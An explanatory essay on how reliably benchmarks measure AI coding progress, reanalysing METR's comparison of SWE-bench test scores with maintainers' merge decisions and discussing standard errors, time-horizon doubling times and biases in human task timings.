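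| What stays constant | Predicted gap in trend, unadjusted | Predicted gap in trend, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Additive offset | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptance share | 17 points a year | 12 points a year |
| False-positive rate | −6 points a year | −7 points a year |
| METR's result (standard error) | 15.5 (4.6) | 9.6 (5.5) |

A constant acceptance share fits best in both columns. A constant false-positive rate fits badly because it predicts that test scores rise more slowly than maintainers' scores, but the test scores rose faster. The prediction from an additive offset is more than three standard errors from the unadjusted result but less than two from the adjusted one, so an additive offset remains possible if the golden baseline is the right correction.

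METR's looser standard, which also counted nearly mergeable patches, supports the same conclusion. Without the adjustment, test scores were 23.8 points higher on average and rose 12.3 points a year faster (standard error 4.0). With a constant share, the expected difference in trend is just under 12 points a year. This isn't independent confirmation, because the same maintainers rated the same patches.

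METR's gap in trend is therefore about what its gap in level would produce if maintainers accepted the same share of passing code from every model. The gap in trend isn't a sign that maintainers' scores grew proportionally more slowly than test scores, but it isn't good evidence that the two grew at the same proportional rate either. Even if the test slope is exactly right, the standard error on the gap means maintainers' scores could have risen each year by anywhere from about 15% to about 95% of their average.

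If the acceptance share stayed constant at the unadjusted average of about 39%, a maintainer who reads every patch that passes the tests would have to read two or three to find one worth merging. Newer models would produce more mergeable patches, but maintainers would still read as many patches to find each one. The tests would also have become much less able to catch bad code, passing about 22% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unacceptable attempts and about 54% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This would fit METR's observation that many attempts by later models passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

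Some readers doubt that the merge rates rose much. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, compared several fits to METR's merge rates by Brier score, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. A gentle upward slope scored 0.0129 and a flat line scored 0.0100. The post concludes that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. If so, the acceptance share fell as test scores rose, and the tests also overstated proportional growth.

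That conclusion is much too strong for a small difference in fit across five models. One reply to *Are LLMs not getting better?* adds that the choice of models may hide a trend. Three of the five are from Anthropic's Sonnet line instead of its larger Opus line, and scores might have risen more clearly if the series had included only each company's flagship models.

### The same results as time horizons

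METR also converted both sets of scores to 50% time horizons. These are in minutes of human working time.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 4 | 31 | 35 | 39 | 50 |
| Maintainers | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Tests ÷ maintainers | 2 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 6 |

If the tests lengthened every horizon by the same factor, all the numbers in the bottom row would be equal. They range from 2 to about 20. GPT-5 has the largest ratio. The maintainers rated its code quality well below that of Anthropic's models, and the ratio reflects that weakness more than any steady change over time. Rounding also affects the ratio when a horizon is only two minutes long.

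A line through the rounded test horizons gives a doubling time of about 4 months, and one through the maintainers' horizons gives about 14 months. The maintainers' trend therefore looks much slower on this scale, although the scores themselves seemed to grow by about the same proportion. METR itself estimates that the doubling time is 9.8 months shorter under the tests, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer. METR says this interval is too wide to take seriously.

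The range is wide partly because a doubling time is one divided by a slope. If the horizon doubles once a year, the doubling time is 12 months, and if it doubles once a decade, it is 120 months. When the slope could plausibly be close to zero, the range of plausible doubling times becomes very wide.

The tasks are also poorly suited to estimating horizons. SWE-bench Verified gives human completion times only as ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour. METR replaced each range with its geometric mean, which is 30 minutes in that example. The tasks span a narrow range of difficulty, so METR often had to extrapolate beyond them to estimate the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. These problems weaken conclusions about the trend more than the finding that the tests overstate the level. METR estimates that the tests overstate Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon by a factor of roughly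 seven, and they gave all five models longer horizons than the maintainers did.

### Does a percentage point have a fixed size?

All these calculations assume that the slope of a benchmark trend is meaningful once the grading is correct. Critics of benchmark trends argue that it often isn't, because a point on a benchmark doesn't always represent the same gain in capability. A thermometer can measure a rate of warming because each degree represents the same change in temperature, but exam scores don't work that way. If one student gets 4 out of 10 and another gets 6, the second is probably better at the subject, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better.

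If a benchmark's designers happen to choose many tasks of similar difficulty, a small improvement in a model can produce a large jump in its score, and a later improvement of the same size can produce almost none. A bend in the trend of scores might therefore come from the mix of tasks. On this view, benchmark scores can usually put models in order, but they can't show how far apart the models are or whether progress is speeding up.

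Each kind of consistent grading error leaves the trend intact only on a particular scale. Suppose a grader adds 15 percentage points to every score, and the true success rate rises from 5% to 25%. The observed scores are 20% and 40%, so the measured gain of 20 points is correct. But the true odds of success rise from 1:19 to 1:3, more than a sixfold increase, while the observed odds rise from 1:4 to 2:3, less than a threefold increase. The same grader therefore badly understates progress when it is measured in odds.

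One response is to build a scale from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model that places the capabilities of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. An AI model scores well when its capability is high relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Because the benchmarks overlap in the AI models they cover, researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach.

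The common scale solves the problem of models reaching 100% on benchmarks, but its units depend on the paper's assumption that a model's accuracy on a benchmark rises roughly in line with its capability. Epoch AI describes an index value on its own as an abstract number and publishes a chart that converts it back into expected scores, using an S-shaped curve for each benchmark. Curves of a different shape could fit the scores nearly as well and would space the models differently on the scale.

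Defenders can reply that reasonable changes to the curve shift individual models' positions without altering the overall trend. It is harder to defend the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, since newer benchmarks may separate the latest models more sharply than older ones separated earlier models. Researchers could check whether the trend survives when they refit the index with different curves, or when they score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release.

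Time horizons may not avoid the problem. Minutes are a real unit with a real zero, but a minute of working time isn't obviously a unit of capability. If capability were proportional to hours, the step from GPT-5's 3 hours to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 would be three times as large as all the progress up to GPT-5, which few people would accept. The logarithmic chart avoids this result by counting doublings instead of hours, but that is also a choice. One argument for it is that the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, so equal steps in difficulty might correspond to doublings.

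The doubling time can be useful for prediction whether or not a doubling is a natural unit of ability. If horizons have followed a fairly straight line on a logarithmic chart for years, researchers can use it to predict the next model's horizon and check the prediction when that model comes out. But the prediction is about task length, so even a correct one wouldn't show that AI has become twice as capable.

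The comparison between tests and maintainers uses more concrete units than either the index or the horizon. Both scores count patches for the same 95 issues, so a rise of 12.5 points means about 12 more issues with a mergeable fix. That number is meaningful to the people who run those projects, even if nobody can say how much more capable a model must be to produce the extra fixes. In these units, the tests overstated the yearly gain, because their rise of 28 points would mean about 27 more issues. Another set of issues might show a different gain, depending on how many of them were just beyond what the older models could do.

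## Why is a rate of improvement harder to estimate than a level?

When researchers average several scores, the chance errors partly cancel. A trend depends on the differences between scores, where the errors can add up. Suppose two models' scores each have a chance error of about 6 points. Their average has an error of about 4 points, because one score will often be too high when the other is too low. The gain from the older model to the newer one has an error of about 8.5 points, twice that of the average. If the models came out six months apart, converting the gain to a yearly rate doubles both the gain and its error, which becomes about 17 points a year.

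### The standard error of a slope

If n models each have a score with chance error σ, then

standard error of the average = σ ÷ √n

standard error of the slope = σ ÷ √(sum of the squared distances of the release dates from their mean)

Adding models reduces the error in both the average and the slope, but the error in the slope also depends on how far apart the release dates are. A hundred models released on the same day would give a very precise average but no information about the trend.

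The maintainer study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), covers five models whose average release date is about 9 April 2025. Each model has a gap between its test score and its adjusted merge rate. The table shows how the study's two main results would change if one model's gap were 10 points too high by chance.

| Model | Release date | Years from the average date | Change in the average gap | Change in the slope of the gap |
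|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | −0.80 | +2 points | −8.0 points a year |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | −0.12 | +2 points | −1.2 points a year |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | +0.12 | +2 points | +1.2 points a year |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | +0.33 | +2 points | +3.3 points a year |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | +0.47 | +2 points | +4.7 points a year |

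The average weights all five models equally, but the slope depends mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out eight months before any of the others. Chance error in that one model's result could almost erase the estimated gap in trend of 9.6 points a year, or nearly double it.

For these dates, the sum of the squared distances is almost exactly 1 when we measure time in years. The slope therefore has a standard error of about σ per year, about 2.2 times the average's standard error of σ ÷ √5, or 0.45σ. METR's published standard errors are 5.5 for the slope and 2.7 for the average, a ratio of 2.0. The formula assumes that every model's gap is equally noisy, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was probably less noisy than the rest because it had the fewest passing patches for maintainers to judge.

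The factor of 2.2 would be different if we measured time in months, but the number of standard errors between an estimate and zero doesn't depend on the unit. The gap in level, 24.2 points, is about nine standard errors from zero. The gap in trend is 1.7 standard errors from zero, because its standard error is twice as large and the estimate is 2.5 times smaller.

A study of this size would often miss a real gap in trend. If the true gap were 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, the result would fail to reach statistical significance nearly 60% of the time.

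### What would make the slope more precise?

The formulas show roughly what METR would have gained from a larger study.

| Design | Standard error of the average gap | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Ten models over the same 15 months | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| All 500 issues instead of 95 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Five models, two at the start of the 15 months and three at the end | 2.7 | 3.9 |
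| Five models over 30 months | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Doubling the time span halves the error in the slope but doesn't reduce the error in the average. Halving the slope's error over the same span would take four times as many models or issues. Choosing models only from the two ends of the period also reduces the slope's error, but then researchers can't see whether the trend was straight in between.

Using a longer time span has a drawback on a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, because scores barely change when models solve almost none or almost all of the tasks, however fast the models are improving.

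The most direct fix would have been to use more issues. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 9.6 points a year, METR would have needed about 245 issues. At the same pass rates, maintainers would have had to read about 680 passing patches instead of 265.

### Different models and projects give different trends

METR repeated its analysis using only the models that were the best available when they came out, which excluded GPT-5. The gap in level barely changed, at 20.6 points (standard error 3.0). The gap in trend fell from 9.6 to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

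The two averages imply that GPT-5's gap was about 39 points, nearly twice the average for the other four models. So more than half of the estimated gap in trend comes from GPT-5. It is also the only OpenAI model in the study, and it came out late in the period. Its weak code quality may reflect a difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, but fitting one line through all five models counts it as a change over time.

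The standard error of 12.1 is about twice what the formula gives when GPT-5 is dropped (about 6), and METR doesn't explain the difference. With either standard error, the result is compatible with no gap in trend.

METR also reports each project separately, with standard errors in brackets.

| Project | Gap in level | Gap in trend |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 points (4.6) | −12.1 points a year (10.0) |
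| Sphinx | 23.3 points (4.1) | 21.4 points a year (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 points (5.2) | 23.7 points a year (10.5) |

The tests overstate the level in every project, by about four standard errors or more, but the estimated gap in trend differs in direction between projects. Data from Sphinx alone would have shown a statistically significant gap in trend, while data from scikit-learn alone would have suggested that the tests understate improvement. If the true gap in trend were the same in all three projects, estimates this far apart would occur only about one time in 70, so the projects, or the people who reviewed for them, probably differ.

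### Why METR's interval is too narrow

METR estimated its standard errors with a bootstrap. It drew a random sample from the study's patches, picking some more than once and skipping others, and recalculated the scores and trend lines. It repeated this many times and used the spread of the results as the standard error.

Every repetition uses the same five models, so METR's intervals for the trend account for uncertainty from the sample of patches but, as METR acknowledges, not from the choice of models. Swapping GPT-5 for another model from mid-2025 could have changed the slope by several points a year, and reviewing more patches from the same five models would not reduce that uncertainty.

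To account for differences between models, we can do a rough calculation that treats each model as a single observation. GPT-5's gap is about 11 points above the line fitted to all five. Even if the other four fell exactly on a line of their own, that much scatter would imply a standard error of about 8 points a year for the trend. Five models are also too few to measure the scatter well, so a 95% interval has to extend about 3.2 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 2.

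| | METR's interval | Interval with models as the observations |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in level | 19 to 29 points | 13 to 35 points |
| Gap in trend | −1 to 20 points a year | −15 to 34 points a year |

The right-hand column is a best case because it assumes that the other four models fall exactly on a line, which they surely don't. Under this treatment, the evaluation still overstates the level, but even the direction of the gap in trend becomes very uncertain.

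Studies with more models can test this sensitivity. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, examines whether METR's time horizons began to grow faster at some point. It removes a random 20% of the models, checks whether a bent line still fits better than a straight one, and repeats this a few thousand times. With five models, removing 20% means removing one, so there are only five versions to try.

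Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four rules for choosing the data. One keeps only models that beat every earlier release, and another keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third uses a sloping line to fill in the days between record-setting models, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four rules, but METR's gap in trend shrank by more than half when METR changed the rule once.

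### A reanalysis that found no improvement

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reanalysis on the blog Entropic Thoughts, draws a much bolder conclusion from the same five models. It uses only the merge rates and compares three descriptions of them: a steady rise, a single step up in late 2024 with no change afterwards, and a flat line.

A line with an adjustable slope always fits a set of points at least as well as a flat one, since its slope can be zero. To make the comparison fairer, the post uses leave-one-out cross-validation. It fits each description to four of the five models, predicts the merge rate of the fifth, and squares the error. After repeating this for each model, it averages the squared errors and takes the square root to get the typical prediction error.

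| Description | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |
| Step, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Rising line | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |

The flat line did best and the rising line did worst, which is the basis for the post's claim that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

The method is a reasonable way to choose a line for making predictions, but the simplest description can predict best even when it is false. Suppose a parent measures a growing child on Monday and Tuesday with a tape that is accurate to about a centimetre. The average of the two readings assumes the child's height is constant, yet it will usually predict Wednesday's reading better than a line drawn through them, because the slope of the line mostly reflects the tape's errors.

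With five models, the rising line is at a similar disadvantage. When the test leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the remaining four models span only seven months. The line through them is very uncertain, and it must be extended back another eight months to predict the missing model's result, while the flat line simply predicts the average of the four.

Before the adjustment for the golden baseline, the merge rates rose by about 12.5 points a year. Suppose that rise was real, and that individual models typically fell 7 or 8 points above or below the line, which is about what the post's scores imply. The flat line would then have a lower expected squared error than the rising line, about 0.012 compared with 0.013, even though the models were improving. With this much scatter, the rising line would have the lower expected error only if the true rise exceeded about 14 points a year.

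The level before the step can't be estimated when the test leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it is the only model in the data released before the end of 2024. The post doesn't explain how this case was handled.

"Over a year" is also more than the data can support. If there was a step up in late 2024, the flat stretch after it lasts seven months, from February to September 2025. The completely flat line covers 15 months, but the post suggests that ability rose during that time. Its postscript says that there may have been another step up since September 2025, and that nobody had measured merge rates carefully enough to tell. It adds that people had also claimed big improvements throughout 2025, and the merge rates didn't support those claims.

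Even a much larger dataset may not settle the shape of a trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's time-horizon results, including exponential growth, faster-than-exponential growth and growth that levels off, and their leave-one-out scores are nearly equal. A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour a curve close to exponential, but when the post's author added the older models, the scores stayed close. All four curves show improvement over the period covered by the data, but they differ in how the trend bends.

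### What the replies added

A LessWrong commenter who objected to the mix of Sonnet and Opus models in *Are LLMs not getting better?* also pointed out that the data stop before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when many programmers noticed a jump in quality. The early cutoff can't show that merge rates rose during the study, but it is a good reason not to extend the flat trend in merge rates to 2026.

GPT-5, which makes the tests' overstatement seem to grow, also makes merge rates seem to rise more slowly. Before the adjustment, maintainers would have merged its patches on only about 17% of issues, below the average for the five models. Without GPT-5, merge rates rise by about 17 points a year instead of 12.5.

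Another reader found "mergeable" too vague to measure ability. They merge everything AI writes for their one-person project and fix problems later. They suspect that human contributors to open-source projects fail first review more than half the time too. A strict standard can still reveal a trend if reviewers apply it consistently, but it can miss progress when patches improve a lot and still fall short.

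One reader who partly agreed with the post argued that the underlying models improve in occasional jumps, perhaps once a year, while the software around them improves steadily. METR ran all five models in the same older scaffold, so the study would have missed most of the gains from better software.

### "No trend was shown" and "there was no trend"

A study can fail to show a trend because there was none or because the study was too small to detect one. To tell these apart, we need to know which trends the data rule out.

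If we count only the chance errors in the patches, METR's unadjusted merge rates rose by between about 4 and 21 points a year, which is fairly good evidence of a rise across these five models. If we treat each model as a single observation, the range is about −11 to 36 points a year. That range includes no improvement, but it also includes 28 points a year, the rate at which the test scores rose, so the merge rates don't show that models in general stopped improving.

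Other evidence is hard to reconcile with a long period without improvement. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes data suggesting that recent models speed up software developers, whereas models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. METR considers this method unreliable now, partly because some developers declined to take part, but it thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues described the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly, though they were not measuring merge rates.

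A null result can be informative when its confidence interval is narrow. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed developers who switched to newer models. Across five upgrades, their merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.9 to +0.2. Like METR's gap in trend, the change isn't statistically significant, but this interval rules out an average increase of more than about 0.2 points. In the upgrades with available scores on SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, the newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher.

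That is good evidence that switching didn't noticeably raise the merge rate, but weaker evidence that the newer models were no better at programming. Only about 4 to 7% of the pull requests in the study's samples closed without a merge, so the merge rate had little room to rise, and developers with a better model may have given it harder work.

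## Can a trend be right when the levels are wrong?

In the maintainer study, METR could measure the overstatement in level much better than the overstatement in trend. In METR's research on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues make roughly the opposite claim. They found that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, and they write that they are more confident in this slope than in the horizon of any particular model. This can be true if the models' scores share the same errors, even though slopes are usually harder to estimate than levels.

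### Errors that models share

Two tasks that take people an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. If a benchmark's hour-long tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model that can do some of them will look better than it should. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks often leaves a time horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction.

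Suppose one model has a true horizon of 8 minutes, and another, released a year later, has a true horizon of 32 minutes.

| | Older model | Newer model | Doublings in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| True horizons | 8 minutes | 32 minutes | 2 |
| Easy tasks, both horizons too long | 16 minutes | 64 minutes | 2 |
| Hard tasks, both horizons too short | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 2 |
| Separate errors, older too short and newer too long | 4 minutes | 64 minutes | 4 |
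| Separate errors, older too long and newer too short | 16 minutes | 16 minutes | 0 |

Every estimate in the last four rows is wrong by a factor of 2. When both models have the same error, the trend is exactly right. When the errors go in opposite directions, progress looks either twice as fast as it was or nonexistent.

Real errors are usually somewhere between identical and unrelated. Let σ be the standard error of each horizon, measured in doublings, and let ρ be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then

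standard error of the average = σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

standard error of the gain = σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

As ρ rises, the average becomes less certain and the gain more certain. When ρ is above 0.6, the gain is the more precise of the two.

METR's data suggest a weaker correlation than that. Across pairs of models, success rates on individual tasks have an average correlation of about 0.7, but much of this arises because all models do worse on longer tasks. After allowing for task length, the correlation is 0.38. If the errors in the horizons are correlated by about the same amount, the error in the estimated gain from one model to the next is only about a fifth smaller than with unrelated errors. This fits METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), which describes the error bars for comparisons between models as "a bit smaller" and says there is little point in asking whether a model is 10% or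 20% above the previous best.

The errors also cancel only between models whose horizons depend on the same tasks. GPT-3 solved none of the tasks in HCAST, the part of METR's collection whose tasks take people from one minute to 30 hours. GPT-4 and the later models that METR ran on its shortest tasks, which take people 30 seconds or less, solved at least 97% of them. So an unlucky choice of hour-long tasks changes recent models' horizons but hardly affects GPT-3's.

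A few such tasks can matter a lot. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes. The model failed every task lasting between two and four hours, which pulled the whole fitted curve down.

Some errors affect just one model. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out makes little difference to most models' horizons, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%.

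### Six years instead of fifteen months

The length of the series is probably a stronger reason to trust the slope than the fact that some errors are shared. From GPT-2 to o3, horizons rose by nearly 12 doublings. If the horizons at each end have independent errors of half a doubling, the error in the total rise is about 0.7 doublings, or 6% of the rise. The maintainer study covered only 15 months, in which horizons would double about 2.2 times at the same pace. The same error would be about a third of that rise.

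Kwa and colleagues first used models from 2023 and 2024 and got a doubling time of about six months, with very wide error bars. Using only the 2024 models gave about three months. To extend the series back to 2019, they wrote 66 short tasks that even GPT-2 could attempt, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks because no existing benchmark was both easy enough to measure GPT-2's abilities and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

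The most recent part of a trend can be unreliable even when the series is long. METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A 35% reduction is about 0.6 doublings, which is a small share of the progress since 2019 but a large share of the progress in any one recent year.

A long series also doesn't show whether scores would have risen at the same speed under another grader, which the maintainer study was meant to test.

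### Horizons at 50% and 80%

If large differences in level often occur alongside similar trends, there is some reason to hope that errors in level don't affect the trend either. Kwa and colleagues offer several such comparisons. In one, their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons but had almost the same doubling time, 204 days compared with 207.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If we measure task length in doublings, METR's β, the steepness of the curve, averages about 0.6. The task then has to be shorter by

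ln 4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings

which is a factor of about 5. If β were the same for every model, every 80% horizon would be a fifth of the 50% one, and the two doubling times would have to be identical.

So the result mainly shows that the curves didn't become systematically steeper or shallower as models improved. They could have, but the result isn't a second measurement of progress. It also may not hold for newer models. METR found that the standard curve depends heavily on how models do on very easy tasks, and that other curves would raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% while lowering their 50% horizons. If those curves are better, the 80% horizon has recently grown faster than the 50% horizon.

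### Messier tasks

Real work is often messier than benchmark tasks. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored each of their longer tasks by counting how many of 16 kinds of "messiness" it had. For example, a task gets a point if a mistake is hard to undo, if the situation changes while the model works, or if the model has no easy way to check its answer.

Models did worse on messier tasks than task length would predict, and each extra point on the messiness score lowered success by roughly 8%. But the trends were similar. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half.

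Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's headline should have been that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks, since METR itself regards these as closer to real work. This is a fair complaint about the level, although the scores are low partly because the messier tasks also tend to be longer. It doesn't show that progress on messy tasks is slower.

The evidence that progress is equally fast is weak, though. The analysis included only 104 tasks, and dividing them by both messiness and length leaves few in each group. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored zero on the messier half, so the comparison covers little more than two years. Scores on the messier half also started lower, so an equal rise in percentage points was a larger proportional rise.

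None of the tasks was very messy. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They found no sign of slower progress on moderately messy software tasks, but progress could still be slower on work far outside that range. The messiness list also leaves out some things that make real work hard, such as needing an original idea.

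The choice of messiness factors could affect the trend. Kwa and colleagues picked factors they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time, and they warn that adjusting for messiness may work less well for models released much earlier or later.

### Contractors and maintainers

The level of a time horizon also depends on whose working time it refers to. Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers and outside contractors took to resolve five issues from one of METR's own software projects. The contractors were 5 to 18 times slower. One issue required simple comments in ten files. A maintainer finished it in five minutes and a contractor took 93, but the AI models never fully completed it.

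The models succeeded about as often as expected from the contractors' times, but much less often than expected from the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon in contractor time might therefore be only 7 to 24 minutes in maintainer time. If the ratio of contractor time to maintainer time were the same for tasks of every length, every horizon would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time wouldn't change.

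After Witkin first published his criticism, readers often told him that the human times might all be wrong in the same way, so the measured rate of progress would still be right. He replies that expertise probably matters more on long tasks than on very short ones, where nobody can save much time. Replacing contractors with experts would then reduce the times for long tasks most, and progress would look slower.

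METR's time horizons may be inflated more for longer tasks, because its own employees timed the shortest tasks while outside contractors timed the longer ones. Suppose the times for the shortest tasks are correct and o3's horizon of 110 minutes is too long by a factor of 5. The rise since GPT-2 then falls from 11.7 doublings to 9.4, and the doubling time lengthens from 207 days to about 260. If o3's horizon is too long by a factor of 18, the doubling time is about 320 days. That would be a substantial error in the trend, but horizons would still be doubling in less than a year.

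Another bias works in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues averaged only the successful human attempts, and on many of the longer tasks fewer than half the attempts succeeded. They therefore think the times for long tasks may be too short, which would make AI progress look slower than it was. The comparison on METR's own project can't show which bias is larger, because it has only four pairs of times, and in three of them the maintainer took five minutes.

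Witkin also correctly objects that the published confidence interval around the trend leaves out error in the human times. Kwa and colleagues did run a separate check, multiplying each task's time by a random factor to see how their forecasts would change. But these random errors are unrelated to task length, so the check couldn't reveal the problem Witkin describes.

### Nine other benchmarks

In July 2025 METR extended the comparison beyond its own tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, science questions, programming, robotics and self-driving. The best models' horizons differed by a factor of more than 100 between benchmarks, according to METR's announcement, which Orban (2025) reproduces in *Jolting hypothesis confirmed*. The doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median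 of about 4 months.

Computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through its screen, is the clearest example of different levels with similar trends. Horizons were only about two minutes, 40 to 100 times shorter than in programming and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate. METR suggests that models were about two years behind in this area, perhaps because of poor tools. In one study METR cites, more than 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

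Across all nine benchmarks, though, "similar" overstates how closely the trends agree. A horizon that doubles every 2.5 months grows about 28-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 17 months grows by about 60%. The comparison is better evidence that rapid growth is common than that every subject has the same trend.

Orban takes the median of 4 months as proof that progress is accelerating, because METR's earlier figure was 7 months. But the 7-month figure covers METR's own tasks since 2019, while the median combines other benchmarks over mostly shorter and more recent periods. The difference could come from the tasks or the dates rather than from acceleration.

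The individual estimates are also rough. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, so METR had to find substitutes.

| Benchmark | Where the human times came from |
|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | The researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Kwa's typical times when practising for job interviews |
| Mock AIME (contest problems) | An assumed division of the three hours allowed for the exam |
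| OSWorld (computer use) | The length of recorded demonstrations |
| Tesla FSD (self-driving) | Driving time, estimated from distance |

For some benchmarks, METR had only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and β, so it assumed β was 0.6, as on its own tasks. This shortcut can distort the trend. When METR tried it on LiveCodeBench, where more detailed results were available, horizons seemed to grow faster than under the full method, because the true β was much higher. On Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, longer videos were hardly more difficult, so METR doubts that a time horizon is meaningful there.

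METR regards any single benchmark's result as fairly noisy and relies on the overall pattern. That is reasonable if the benchmarks' errors are unrelated. In a comment on the website Transformer, which published his article, Witkin objects that the benchmarks have many of the same faults as METR's own tasks. METR acknowledges that the benchmarks may share a bias, because people may tend to create them in areas where they expect progress soon. Areas where AI is improving slowly would then be missing from the comparison.

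### Would the trend survive a different grader?

These comparisons changed the success rate, the type of task or the people used as a reference, but nearly all the results still came from automatic checks, such as software tests and answer keys. If such checks had become more lenient towards the work of newer models, all the trends would be too steep, and comparing them would not reveal the error. METR says it doesn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of improvement.

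Self-driving is an exception, because METR counted a drive as successful until the human driver took over. It was also the slowest to improve, with a doubling time of about 20 months, according to the full post. But driving differs from the other tasks in many ways, and METR thinks Tesla's competitor Waymo was probably far ahead, so we can't attribute the slow trend to the use of human judgement in scoring.

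Kwa and colleagues tried giving partial credit where the task allowed it, instead of marking each attempt as a pass or fail. This nearly doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, to almost two hours. They think it also made the trend too steep, because longer tasks were more likely to offer partial credit. The scoring was still automatic, but this shows that a different marking rule can change the trend as well as the level.

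Human graders scored only the issues from METR's own project. The project's maintainers rated the work of three models from 0 to 1, based on how close it was to being mergeable. METR had split one of the five issues in two, and the average scores across the six tasks were about 0.06 for GPT-4o, 0.24 for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.29 for o1. The order matches their release dates, but all three models came out in 2024, and almost all the points came from two of the tasks.

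## What makes a measurement error grow or shrink as models improve?

A constant error can make every time horizon too long and still leave the doubling time correct. An error that changes from earlier models to later ones, known as drift, goes straight into the doubling time. If a model's error factor is its measured horizon divided by its true horizon, then

measured doublings = true doublings + log₂(newer model's error factor ÷ older model's error factor)

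Suppose a benchmark overstates an older model's horizon by 10% and a newer model's by 40%. The difference in error adds log₂(1.4 ÷ 1.1), or about a third of a doubling, to the measured progress between them. A benchmark that understates newer models more than older ones would instead hide some of the progress.

### Task times that are wrong at one end of the scale

Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using published results for six models from late 2023 and 2024, and found that time horizons doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days. The researchers suspect that the human completion times explain the difference.

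The benchmark's annotators based their time ranges on an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR assigned a single figure to each range and checked those figures by having its contractors work through six of the issues.

| Annotators' range | Time METR used | Average time contractors took |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes (four issues) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | Not timed |
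| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes (two issues) |

The listed times were about right for the longer issues but too short by a factor of more than eight for the easiest ones. Weaker models mostly solve easy issues, so their estimated horizons were much too short.

A simplified example shows the effect on the trend. Suppose the benchmark lists the easiest issues as taking 4 minutes when they take a contractor 32, but correctly lists longer issues as taking 128 minutes. An older model succeeds on half of the easiest issues, and a model released a year later succeeds on half of the longer ones.

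| | Older model's horizon | Newer model's horizon | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' time | 32 minutes | 128 minutes | 2 | 183 days |
| Listed time | 4 minutes | 128 minutes | 5 | 73 days |

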